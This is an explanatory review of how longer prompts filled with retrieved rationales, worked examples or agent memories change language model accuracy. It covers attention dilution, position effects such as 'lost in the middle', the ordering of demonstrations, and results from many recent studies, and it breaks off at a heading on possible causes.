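# How long prompts full of retrieved rationales degrade a language model's use of them

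## Retrieved rationales and how a model reads a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt, which is text supplied by a user or a program, and computes its continuation piece by piece. Answers to hard questions can improve when a search program retrieves rationales, which are written reasoning from earlier, similar problems, from a store and adds them to the prompt. One rationale often helps, but adding more can make the answers worse, even when the prompt takes up a small part of the length the model accepts.

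Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about four characters long and that 100 tokens make about 75 words. These ratios are rough because capital letters and even a leading space change how a word splits. The ratios also differ in other languages.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, prompt and output together. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's documentation page for the Claude models, this includes standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for one of its strongest models, lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. A million tokens is about 750,000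 English words, and three unedited pieces of model reasoning would fill roughly one per cent of a million-token window.

So the context window seldom limits a prompt of this sort. A more useful measure is the usable length, which is the prompt length up to which a model still performs a given task about as well as on a short prompt. Anthropic warns that "more context isn't automatically better" and calls the fall in reliability as input grows context rot, a term coined in 2025.

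A demonstration, or shot, is a worked example placed in the prompt. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to pick up a task from a few demonstrations without any change to its parameters, the numbers set during training. Some demonstrations contain only a question and its answer, while others add a rationale, the written reasoning that leads from question to answer.

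Rationales differ a good deal in length and tidiness. At one end is the thinking trace, the long, unedited reasoning that many current models write before they answer, detours and corrections included. At the other is the distilled rationale, a short rewriting that keeps the method or the lesson. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, produced distilled rationales in several styles from the same traces. One is a sheet of at most seven steps. Another boils the trace down in three passes to a single insight, and a third lists the likely mistakes and how to catch them. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of searching a store of text and adding what turns up to the prompt.)

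### Building one prompt

Retrieval starts with a store of solved problems. Arabzadeh and colleagues' main store held about 59,000, most of them mathematical, each with a trace that one of Google's Gemini models wrote. An encoder, which is a smaller neural network, turns each stored item into a vector, a long list of numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar content vectors that point in similar directions. These steps happen once, before any new question arrives.

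When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector. The program compares that vector with every stored one, usually by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In top-k retrieval, the program keeps the k items with the highest scores, where k is a number the designer picks. It then pastes the text of those items before the new question, adds a line of instruction, and sends everything to the model. In Arabzadeh and colleagues' template, the instruction is to solve the main problem with the help of hints from the examples. Three numbered examples follow, and then the problem.

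The encoder measures how similar the new problem is to a stored one without solving either, and people who build such systems hope that similar problems can be solved by the same method. No step in this procedure checks whether the stored solution applies to the new problem.

An invented case shows how that hope can fail. Suppose k is 2 and the finished prompt runs like this:

> Solve the main problem. The examples may contain useful methods.
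>
> Example 1. One tap fills a tank in 6 hours. Another tap fills a second tank in 3 hours, and it opens only when the first tank is full. How long until both tanks are full? *The taps run one after the other, so the times add: 6 + 3 = 9. Answer: 9 hours.*
>
> Example 2. Ines can paint a fence in 10 hours and Tom can paint it in 15. How long do they need together? *In one hour Ines paints 1/10 of the fence and Tom paints 1/15. Together they paint 1/6 of it per hour. Answer: 6 hours.*
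>
> Main problem. One tap fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills the same tank in 3 hours. How long do they need with both running?

The answer is 2 hours, because the taps together fill 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 of the tank each hour. The fence rationale uses this method, though it has no taps, no tank and different numbers. The tap rationale shares nearly all its words with the main problem, but its method gives 9 hours, which is longer than either tap takes alone. An encoder that responds to wording would probably rank the tap rationale first, so with k set to 1, the fence rationale might never have reached the prompt.

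### Where such prompts occur

The oldest setting is few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes worked examples with reasoning. People used to write the examples by hand and use the same ones for every question, but retrieval lets a program choose new ones each time. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) retrieved examples from a public collection of about 114,000 solved problems by comparing each new question with the questions in the collection. Each example contained a question, a full trace by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and an answer.

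Arabzadeh and colleagues' retrieval over thinking traces looks much the same, but the encoder compares the new question with the text of the trace or its distilled version. Long traces can also be stored in pieces of 512 tokens. These pieces are easier to search and add less text to the prompt, though a piece may well begin in the middle of an argument.

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as clicking through a website. An agent memory stores lessons or records from earlier tasks, which a program searches when a new task begins. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues' *ReasoningBank* (2025) starts with an empty store. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Failed tasks also produce items, which serve as warnings. For a new task, the program finds the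 k most similar earlier tasks and adds their items to the agent's standing instructions, with a request to discuss explicitly whether each item is relevant before acting. Because k counts past tasks rather than items, even k = 1 can add three items.

Rationales can be inserted during the model's reasoning as well as at the front of the prompt. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) describes a system that interrupts the reasoning, inserts a similar question with its solution after the words "Wait, let me check again", and lets the model continue. It repeats this at each reasoning step until the token budget runs out, so the text the model must process grows as it reasons.

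### Attention and position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer keeps a vector for every token and updates those vectors at each layer. Attention moves information from one token to another.

It works as follows. For the token it is currently revising, a layer computes a vector called the query. For each token that could supply information it computes a key and a value, which are vectors too. The score of token i, written s_i, is the dot product of the query with that token's key, a number that grows as the two vectors line up. (The layer also divides by the square root of the key's length, to stop scores from growing large merely because the vectors have many entries.) It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

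$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available tokens, including token i, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Because of the exponential, raising a token's score by one point makes its weight about 2.7 times as large relative to the others. The revised vector is essentially the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

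Adding a token to the prompt adds a term to the denominator, so if the other scores stay the same, every other weight falls. Attention dilution is this fall in the weight on relevant tokens as other tokens are added. The size of the fall depends on the added tokens' scores. A token with a very low score has almost no effect. Competing text, meaning text that resembles the relevant passage closely enough to draw attention from it, has a much larger effect. The tap rationale above may be an example.

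A rationale receives many attention weights, because each layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and large models today have many more. Vaswani and colleagues introduced heads partly because a single weighted average over many positions blurs them together, and several smaller averages can keep them distinct. Any single reported attention weight on a passage therefore comes from a particular head, layer and point in the output, or from averaging over them.

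In a model that generates text, a token also cannot draw on later tokens, because the attention layer sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the rationales come before the question, the model therefore processes them without the question. Only the tokens of the question, and those the model writes afterwards, can draw on both. The rationales remain available as the model writes, so they can influence its reasoning about the new problem and, separately, its final answer.

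The scores so far depend only on what the tokens are. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that shuffling the input therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. A model like that would have trouble telling which answer belongs to which example, so transformers also encode each token's position. The 2017 design added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Many later models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of dimensions in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The two angles subtract in the dot product, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

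The formula does not guarantee that nearby tokens get the most attention under this scheme because, as Li points out, its terms go up and down with distance instead of falling steadily. Position effects, which are changes in accuracy caused only by where the relevant passage is in the prompt, therefore come at least partly from what the model learned in training.

Training length matters too. Li gives the example of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens. Of the 128 dimensions in each of its heads, 36 turn so slowly that they never complete a full circle within that length. A longer prompt rotates them to angles that did not occur in training. Engineers can extend a model's context window by rescaling the positions, but the simplest method makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Li concludes that being able to compute positions beyond the training length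 does not make a model reliable there, which is one reason to distinguish the context window from the usable length.

### Three ways for a rationale to fail

Say the model answers the tap question with "9 hours". Three different faults could lie behind that.

The fence rationale may never have entered the prompt. This is a retrieval failure, and the model cannot make up for it, however capable it is. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, the stored fact is that Amara writes postcards to a childhood teacher only when physically in her hometown. The search returns a vaguer note, that she writes them "only during certain visits to places". If asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model can only say maybe. Sometimes the store contains nothing suitable. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts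 that as a retrieval failure too, since the result for the model is the same.

The second possibility is that the fence rationale is in the prompt but the model fails to find it, meaning that its tokens contribute almost nothing to the answer. The third is that the model uses a rationale badly. It may follow a method that does not fit, copy a number, or choose the right method but apply it incorrectly. If the answer had been "6 hours", one would suspect that the model had found the fence rationale and copied its result. The answer "9 hours" suggests that the model followed the tap rationale. It may have missed the fence rationale, or found it but given the tap rationale more weight.

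Research on agent memory often treats overlooking a memory and misusing it as the same failure. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* counts a utilization failure whenever the prompt contained at least one relevant memory and the answer was still wrong. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in conversations, likewise uses "evidence-use failure" for both clues the model overlooks and clues it combines incorrectly. The distinction matters for long prompts because shortening the prompt might fix overlooking but do little about misuse.

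*Know It, Act on It* (2026) comes closest to a test that separates them. In its example, an assistant recommends a picnic in an open field to a user with a pollen allergy. The researchers rerun the failed case with the relevant passage of the old conversation supplied directly, and then with only the bare fact, "This user has a pollen allergy". If the passage corrects the answer, they attribute the failure to retrieval. If only the bare fact corrects it, they conclude that the model could not extract the fact from the passage. If neither does, they conclude that the model had the fact and did not apply it.

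With long prompts, this test cannot distinguish a search that missed the passage from a model that overlooked it among the others. In either case, the model could be expected to succeed once given the passage directly. So with rationales it makes sense to check first whether the useful one was in the prompt, and then to ask the question again with that rationale alone. If the model still fails, it is misusing the rationale or cannot solve the problem even with help. If it succeeds, the other text did the harm, either by hiding the useful rationale or by offering a more tempting method, but the rerun does not show which.

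Raising k can fix a retrieval failure. In the invented case, going from one rationale to two brings the fence into the prompt. But each added rationale scored lower than those already there and makes the prompt longer, so a designer who raises k to avoid missing the right rationale also gives the model more text in which to overlook it and more methods to misapply.

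## How accuracy changes as rationales are added

Ouyang and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying how many past tasks their agent memory, ReasoningBank, drew lessons from for each prompt. They used the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which an agent works on copies of real websites. One task asks for the date of a customer's first purchase, and another asks for the cheapest top-rated pair of men's shoes. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, and had at most 30 steps per task. A task counted as a success only if the final answer or the final state of the site exactly matched a preset goal.

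The agent succeeded on 73 of 187 tasks (39.0%) without memory and on 93 (49.7%) with one retrieved experience. Success then fell to 86 tasks (46.0%) with two experiences, 85 (45.5%) with three and 83 (44.4%) with four. With four experiences, the agent had lost half of the 20-task gain it made with one.

The ten-task gap between one experience and four could easily be chance. If the number of experiences made no difference and every run had a true success rate of about 47%, a gap at least that large would still appear in about three of every ten pairs of runs. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they used the same tasks, so a paired test could be more sensitive. Even so, a paired test would find a ten-task gap significant at the usual 5% level only if the two runs disagreed on about 20 tasks or fewer. That seems unlikely, because the model chose its words with some randomness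 and every run filled its own store as it went, so one early success could change the lessons available later. As a rough guide to the noise, *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), which ran ReasoningBank on other benchmarks, reports spreads of 1.5 to 3.8 points around its scores.

There is still some evidence for the decline, since the four scores fall in strict order, which would happen only once in 24 times if the four settings were equally good. But most of the loss comes between one experience and two, and the last three scores are within three tasks of each other. The evidence for the 20-task gain from the first experience is stronger. Chance alone would produce a gain or loss that large about 4% of the time, and memory also helped all three models that Ouyang and colleagues tested on the full set of 684 WebArena tasks, by 4.6 to 8.3 points.

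If the decline is real, length is an unlikely cause, because four experiences make at most a dozen short items, perhaps a thousand tokens. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra lessons conflict or add noise. The instructions may also contribute, since the agent has to discuss every item before every action. That can mean up to a dozen discussions per step, many about lessons from rather different tasks.

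### Other agent memories

In several newer memory systems, accuracy also rises and then falls as more memories are retrieved, though the peak varies. In *MemCollab* (2026), a system that lets different models share lessons, the peak depended on the task, but retrieving three memories worked well across tasks. *MemRL* (2026) compared sparse, moderate and dense retrieval on computer science questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, and moderate retrieval did best.

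*LatentMem* (2026) compares its system with G-Memory, an older one that adds raw records of earlier attempts to the prompt. On KodCode, a set of programming problems, G-Memory scored 72.95% with three records and 70.25% with five. LatentMem, which compresses whatever it retrieves into a fixed-length representation, kept improving as the number of records rose. This suggests that G-Memory's accuracy fell because of the form in which the model received the extra records, rather than because the records were useless, though the comparison comes from the people who built LatentMem.

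One "memory" may be a three-sentence lesson in one study and the full record of a task in another, so the counts are not directly comparable. This may explain some results that look like exceptions. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) retrieved either three or five full records for tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, and success differed by less than two points for each of three models. But a separate model first rewrites those records to suit the current task, so the agent may not have to read much more text with five than with three. In *From Experience to Strategy* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters improved steadily as the number of short strategies in its prompt rose from zero to three. MemCollab and G-Memory also did well with about three, so this improvement is consistent with their declines at higher counts.

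*LabBook* (2026) tested the other extreme, a prompt that contains everything. A language model improved programs over 30 rounds of experiments, with either the full history in the prompt or a compact notebook and the option of looking up individual experiments. The notebook with look-up scored 0.945 on a geometric placement problem and 0.994 on a delivery-routing problem, compared with 0.889 and 0.878 for the full history, which cost more than twice as much. A notebook without look-up did far worse than the full history, scoring about 0.63 and 0.67. Another version replaced look-up with a prompt that always included the notebook, the latest experiment and the best experiment so far. It scored slightly higher than the full history on the placement problem but lower on the routing problem, so adding one high-scoring record to a notebook is not always enough.

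Accuracy peaks at a much larger number of retrieved memories when they record facts than when they record methods. On 500 questions about long chat histories, *MemMachine* (2026) answered 87.0% correctly with 20 retrieved passages, 91.2% with 30 and 89.0% with 50. The drop from 30 to 50 passages is 11 questions, again within the range of chance, and it depended on the model, with GPT-5-mini handling the extra text better than the larger GPT-5. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory for patients' health records, the system LightMem improved from two retrieved memories to ten and got worse at 20, while another, A-Mem, improved markedly with more. A question about facts may need several passages from different conversations, each supplying part of the answer. Rationales are less likely to add up this way, since a problem usually needs one method and a second may compete with it.

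A larger store can still improve accuracy, because it gives the search better candidates without making the prompt longer. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, an agent's accuracy on new tasks rose from 37.8% to a peak of 52.4% as it learned from more earlier tasks, up to 1,000.

### Labelled examples without reasoning

Experiments with plain labelled examples can use many more of them, because each example is short. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models between 0 and 160 examples. Most models' performance eventually declined as examples were added, and the paper coined the term over-prompting for this decline. The models sorted sentences from software specifications into functional requirements, which state what a program has to do, and non-functional requirements, which state how well it has to do it. Of the three methods used to select examples,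 TF-IDF worked best for nearly every model. It scores two sentences as similar when they share words that are rare elsewhere.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, while Mistral-7B kept improving. LLaMA-3.2-3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start, and with more than 20 examples it either labelled every requirement functional or guessed.

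These prompts were short by modern standards. PROMISE, one of the two collections of requirements, has about 12,000 words in some 600 sentences, so 160 examples come to roughly 3,200 words, or a little over 4,000 tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo has the smallest context window of the seven models, at 16,000 tokens, and GPT-4o has 128,000. Noise is a weaker explanation here than it was for ReasoningBank, because the decline was clearer on PURE, which has about ten times as many labelled sentences and should therefore give less noisy results.

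Tang and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 8 billion parameters to make good use of examples. Their results fit this badly, since Mistral-7B is below that size and kept improving, while GPT-3.5-turbo is far above it and declined. How much the model still had to learn about the task may matter more. When they relabelled PROMISE to match the current version of the industry standard, all seven models peaked at fewer examples. Tang and colleagues think the new categories were closer to what the models already knew. Adding retrieved examples also makes the prompt longer and its added examples less relevant at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

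Performance can also fall and then partly recover with far fewer examples. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 examples in the prompt. They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed articles and wrongly assigned ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.907 without examples, 0.757 with one and 0.635 with two, then 0.715 with three, 0.785 with five and 0.781 with eight. The initial drop is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval is 0.864 to 0.945 without examples and 0.574 to 0.694 with two.

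Dwivedi and Soni propose that a couple of examples cause the model to deliberate about them, and that further examples return it to short answers, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that two examples illustrate at most two of the four topics, which could draw answers towards those two. Accuracy recovers most once there are enough examples to cover all four. They used one fixed set of examples, grouped by topic, so another set might produce a different curve.

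Of the other four models, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained at most 0.04 to 0.05, too little to distinguish from chance with 200 articles. Llama 4 Scout did best without examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 with no examples, 0.865 with one and 0.553 with eight. This last model probably learned the answer format from the first example, since it must already have been able to recognize news topics fairly well to improve that much.

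Part of the apparent decline in the first analysis came from the scoring program, which failed to find a topic in up to 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers. A better program raised the model's score for five examples from 0.256 to 0.785. Dwivedi and Soni say the first program missed topics inside long sentences, but the code they print would find the topic in their sample sentence, so the U-shape in Llama 3.3 70B's results deserves some caution. Other studies could have the same problem, since a model that writes longer answers as its prompt grows can lose points without classifying any worse.

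### Worked solutions with their reasoning

Adding reasoning to the examples has given mixed results from the start. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, tried one, three and five examples on medical tasks with models of that period. On questions that called for reasoning, one or three examples worked best. Results on writing tasks, such as summarizing a hospital stay, kept improving with more examples, probably because examples show the style to aim for. Results on tasks such as picking out disease names were worse with any examples than with none.

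For newer models, even the first few solutions may help little. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested eight worked examples per question, retrieved by several methods. In most combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was about the same as with no examples, or lower, and varying the number of examples rarely changed that. The examples mainly helped the models give answers in the expected format. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning models, which write a thinking trace before answering, lost accuracy when given retrieved traces, and lost more as the number of traces rose. The content of the examples also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model trained only to continue text, found that longer solutions in the examples generally raised scores on competition mathematics.

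*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on many rationales, with up to 128 demonstrations per prompt. CoT-ICL stands for chain-of-thought in-context learning. Four tasks were classification, such as recognizing what a bank customer wants, and their demonstrations had only labels. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions about detective novels, and each of their demonstrations included a full rationale. A geometry demonstration was about 30 times as long as one from the banking task, and the longest prompts reached 131,000 tokens.

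Classification accuracy improved steadily with more examples. On the reasoning tasks, ordinary models, which answer without a separate thinking trace, were unstable and often got worse, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost accuracy. The charts somewhat exaggerate this contrast because they rescale each curve by its own spread, so a one-point fluctuation can look as large as a ten-point rise. An appendix gives unscaled accuracy on geometry for two of the ordinary models, averaged over five random orders of the examples. Qwen2.5-14B barely changed, scoring 58.4% with 16 examples and 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, but its scores varied by 4 to 8 points from one order to the next.

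Reasoning models did better. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.18% on geometry with 16 demonstrations to 73.07% with 128, about 33 more of the 479 problems. The whole gain came in the last doubling, as the model scored 65.76% with 32 demonstrations and 65.14% with 64. Its accuracy on number theory rose more steadily, averaging 86.3, 88.1, 88.9 and 91.2% over five random orders with 16, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations. On the detective questions, it fell from 75.97% to 72.73%, a difference of about five questions. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved on the detective questions from 80.52% to 85.71% but stayed at about 75% to 76% on geometry regardless of the number of demonstrations.

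One of the clearest declines in the paper occurred when a reasoning model was given another model's rationales. Qwen3-8B solved 89.6% of number theory problems with 32 solutions written by the larger Qwen3-14B, and 81.2% with 128. With its own solutions, it solved 91.1% with 64 and 88.5% with 128. Chung and colleagues found more generally that models did best with their own rationales, even when some of those ended in wrong answers, and that stronger models depended less on having their own. They conclude that a demonstration helps only if the model can follow it.

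They claim more broadly that reasoning models learn procedures from the demonstrations and do not just match patterns. With 128 demonstrations, switching off the thinking trace lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.07% to 65.76%, so the gain depended on the trace. For a more direct test, they kept every question and answer but replaced all the rationales with a copy of the first one. This made almost no difference with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 67.01% to 65.76% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.07% to 70.56%.

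Chung and colleagues interpret those drops as evidence that the models use the steps in the rationales, but the drops are 6 and 12 problems out of 479. Going from 16 demonstrations to 128, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with the proper rationales and 8.1 with the useless ones, while Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and about 3.6. Half or more of the benefit therefore came from something other than the matching rationales, perhaps the questions and answers themselves or the repetition of the format.

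### Similar questions and the order of examples

Top-k retrieval assumes that the most similar stored problems are the most useful, and Chung and colleagues tested this. They ranked the available examples by how similar their questions were to the new one, then built one prompt from the most similar and another from the least similar. The similar examples did better in the banking task, but in geometry, number theory and the detective questions they did consistently worse than both the dissimilar examples and the original, unselected ones.

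One of their examples shows how this can happen. In a right triangle with legs of 60 and 80, a line from the right angle meets the longest side at a right angle, and the task is to find the length of one of the two pieces into which it cuts that side. The solution compares areas to get the line's length, 48, and then uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 64. The search returned another problem about finding a length in a diagram full of right triangles. But its triangles have angles of 30 and 60 degrees, so its solution just halves 24 to get 12 and halves 12 to get 6. The model tended to reuse those steps and reach a wrong answer.

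The result supports the concern that a higher k brings in more methods to misapply, but it does not quite prove that similarity is harmful. Chung and colleagues placed the most similar example first, farthest from the question, so position may have affected accuracy. A prompt full of near-duplicates also covers fewer methods than a mixed one.

The order of the demonstrations matters too. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same demonstrations into five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. The variation stayed small in classification but grew with the number of demonstrations in reasoning tasks. When they repeated this with a new sample, accuracy varied more at the highest number of demonstrations than at 16 for three of the four models they list, and slightly less for Qwen3-14B.

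They explain this by analogy with a textbook, in which each chapter should follow smoothly from the one before. To measure smoothness, they turn each demonstration, with its question, rationale and answer, into a vector. A prompt then traces a path through the space of these vectors, from the first demonstration to the last. Let d_i be the step that leads to demonstration i, meaning its vector minus the previous one. At demonstration i the path turns by an angle θ_i, whose cosine is the cosine similarity of the step in and the step out:

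$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{d_i\cdot d_{i+1}}{|d_i|\,|d_{i+1}|}$$

The angle is 0 degrees if the path goes straight on and 180 degrees if it doubles back. The total curvature of the order is the sum of these angles. Across random orders, higher curvature went with lower accuracy (correlation about −0.55).

Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for an order with low curvature. Even 16 demonstrations have about 21 trillion possible orders, too many to check, so the method treats the task like planning a delivery route that returns to its start. It scores every pair of demonstrations by adding the distance between them to an estimate of how sharply the path would turn there. Including distance keeps the path from making long jumps just to stay straight. Starting from one demonstration, the method repeatedly moves to the lowest-scoring next one, then reverses stretches of the route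 wherever that lowers the total. It then cuts the loop at its longest link to get a sequence. It tries up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result, which takes under a minute in total on an ordinary processor.

The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations (75.37% to 80.79%). Across the 24 combinations of task, model and number of demonstrations that Chung and colleagues list for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B, the gain averages about 1.6 points and is slightly negative in five. A second experiment shows more clearly that order has an effect. It compared the smooth order with a jagged one that used the same demonstrations and still kept similar ones together, but deliberately included sharp turns. The smooth order was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by about 4 points on average with 16 demonstrations and by less than 2 with 128. This narrowing gap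 doesn't fit well with the idea that order matters more as demonstrations accumulate.

Ordering the demonstrations more smoothly did not make longer prompts better either. When Chung and colleagues ordered them with a second encoder, GPT-5.2's geometry score fell with each increase in their number, from 80.37% with 16 demonstrations to 75.11% with 128. For this model and task, the best prompts were among the shortest they tried.

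### Where more helped, levelled off or hurt

The table collects the main results. "Score" is accuracy or success rate in per cent, except where it is F1.

| Effect of adding more | Items in the prompt | Model and task | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Short strategies, 0 to 3 | 4-billion-parameter model, seven benchmarks | Steady rise | *From Experience to Strategy* |
| Helped | Labelled examples, 0 to 160 | Mistral-7B, two kinds of software requirement | Steady rise | Tang and colleagues |
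| Helped | Solutions with rationales, 16 to 128 | Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.3 to 91.2 | Chung and colleagues |
| Helped, but only past 64 | Solutions with rationales, 16 to 128 | Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 to 73.1 | Chung and colleagues |
| Levelled off | Records of earlier tasks, 3 or 5 | Three models, online shopping | Less than 2 points apart | *Just-in-Time Memory* |
| Levelled off | Labelled examples, up to 160 | DeepSeek-V3, two kinds of software requirement | Plateau | Tang and colleagues |
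| Levelled off | Solutions with rationales, 16 to 128 | GPT-5.2, geometry, original order | 76.0 to 75.8 | Chung and colleagues |
| Hurt, possibly by chance | Past experiences, 1 to 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, web shopping | 49.7 to 44.4 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Hurt, possibly by chance | Passages of old conversations, 30 to 50 | Questions about chat histories | 91.2 to 89.0 | *MemMachine* |
| Hurt | Raw records, 3 to 5 | G-Memory, programming | 73.0 to 70.3 | *LatentMem* |
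| Hurt | Labelled examples, past about 5 to 20 | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Slow decline | Tang and colleagues |
| Hurt, then partly recovered | Labelled examples, 0, 2 and 5 | Llama 3.3 70B, news topics | F1 of 0.907, 0.635, 0.785 | Dwivedi and Soni |
| Hurt | Another model's solutions, 32 to 128 | Qwen3-8B, number theory | 89.6 to 81.2 | Chung and colleagues |

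## Where in the prompt a rationale stands

Accuracy changed when Chung and colleagues shuffled the same demonstrations, so a rationale's place in the prompt may matter as well as its content. The experiment that made position effects well known used facts instead of rationales. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, the researchers built a list of 10, 20 or 30 passages, mostly of at most 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the passages that a search program had scored as most relevant among those without it. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

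Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped by more than 20 percentage points between the best position and the worst. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

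Thirty such passages total about 3,000 tokens. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo produced almost the same curve as the standard 4,000-token version, so the larger context window did not increase the usable length.

Liu and colleagues also gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of long random strings and asked for the string paired with a given one. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. Other models again did worst when the right pair was in the middle, and the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. The task required no understanding of the text, so at least part of the problem for those models was finding the right line.

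### What remains of the dip in newer models

The dip has become much smaller on short lists of facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 passages and 500 questions per language, placing the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last passage. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, and chance alone will usually produce a small gap between the best and worst of five positions. Most models still did better at the two ends than in the middle, though, so some of the effect is probably real.

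The gap also depended on language. In Arabic, it was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 but only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Letting a model write a thinking trace flattened the curve further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with a trace than without one. In 38% of them, the model without a trace failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in another 28% it cited passages but not the most relevant one.

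This test was easier than the 2023 experiment in one respect, which may explain some of the improvement. Its 19 other passages were random picks from the same collection, whereas the 2023 experiment used the closest matches a search could find. A prompt full of retrieved rationales is more like the 2023 version, because the search picks every item for its resemblance to the question.

Mid-sized models still show the dip in another recent test. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on a long list of passages and raised the attention that chosen passages received. Raising it for roughly the 5th to the 25th passage inverted the curve, with much better accuracy in the middle. Raising it for every passage helped mostly at the ends and sometimes made the dip slightly worse. So these models could use the middle passages but had given them too little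 attention relative to the ends.

Much larger position effects appear when the prompt is longer and the relevant passage is short. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) placed one relevant passage among about 20,000 tokens of related but useless text and tested seven models. They wrote short, medium and long versions of each relevant passage, all containing the answer. On biomedical questions, the short version was the bare answer, and the long one added a database query and the rows it returned. With the short version, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the passage came at the start and 33% when it came near the end. With the long version, it scored 84% at the start and 65% near the end. Given either version with no other text, it scored 96%.

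Bianchi and colleagues' mathematics test comes closest to a prompt of retrieved rationales. The short version of the relevant passage gave only the problem's final answer, the medium one added a textbook solution, and the long one added up to 5,000 tokens of a thinking trace by DeepSeek-R1. The competing text consisted of traces for unrelated problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy varied by 72 points across positions with the short passage and by 20 with the long one. Long passages kept their advantage when the number of competing traces rose from 5 to 15, or from about 25,000 tokens to 75,000.

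They suggest that a longer passage has more relevant tokens to attract attention. It also makes up a larger share of the prompt, as they acknowledge, and may state the answer more than once, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped. The result is a concern for prompts that mix formats, since a model could easily miss a distilled rationale of 100 tokens among full traces unless it is near the start. It applies less to prompts in which every rationale is short. The models are also older than GPT-5.2, and the passages solved the exact problem asked. A retrieved rationale solves a different problem, so the model has to adapt the method after finding it.

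### Possible causes

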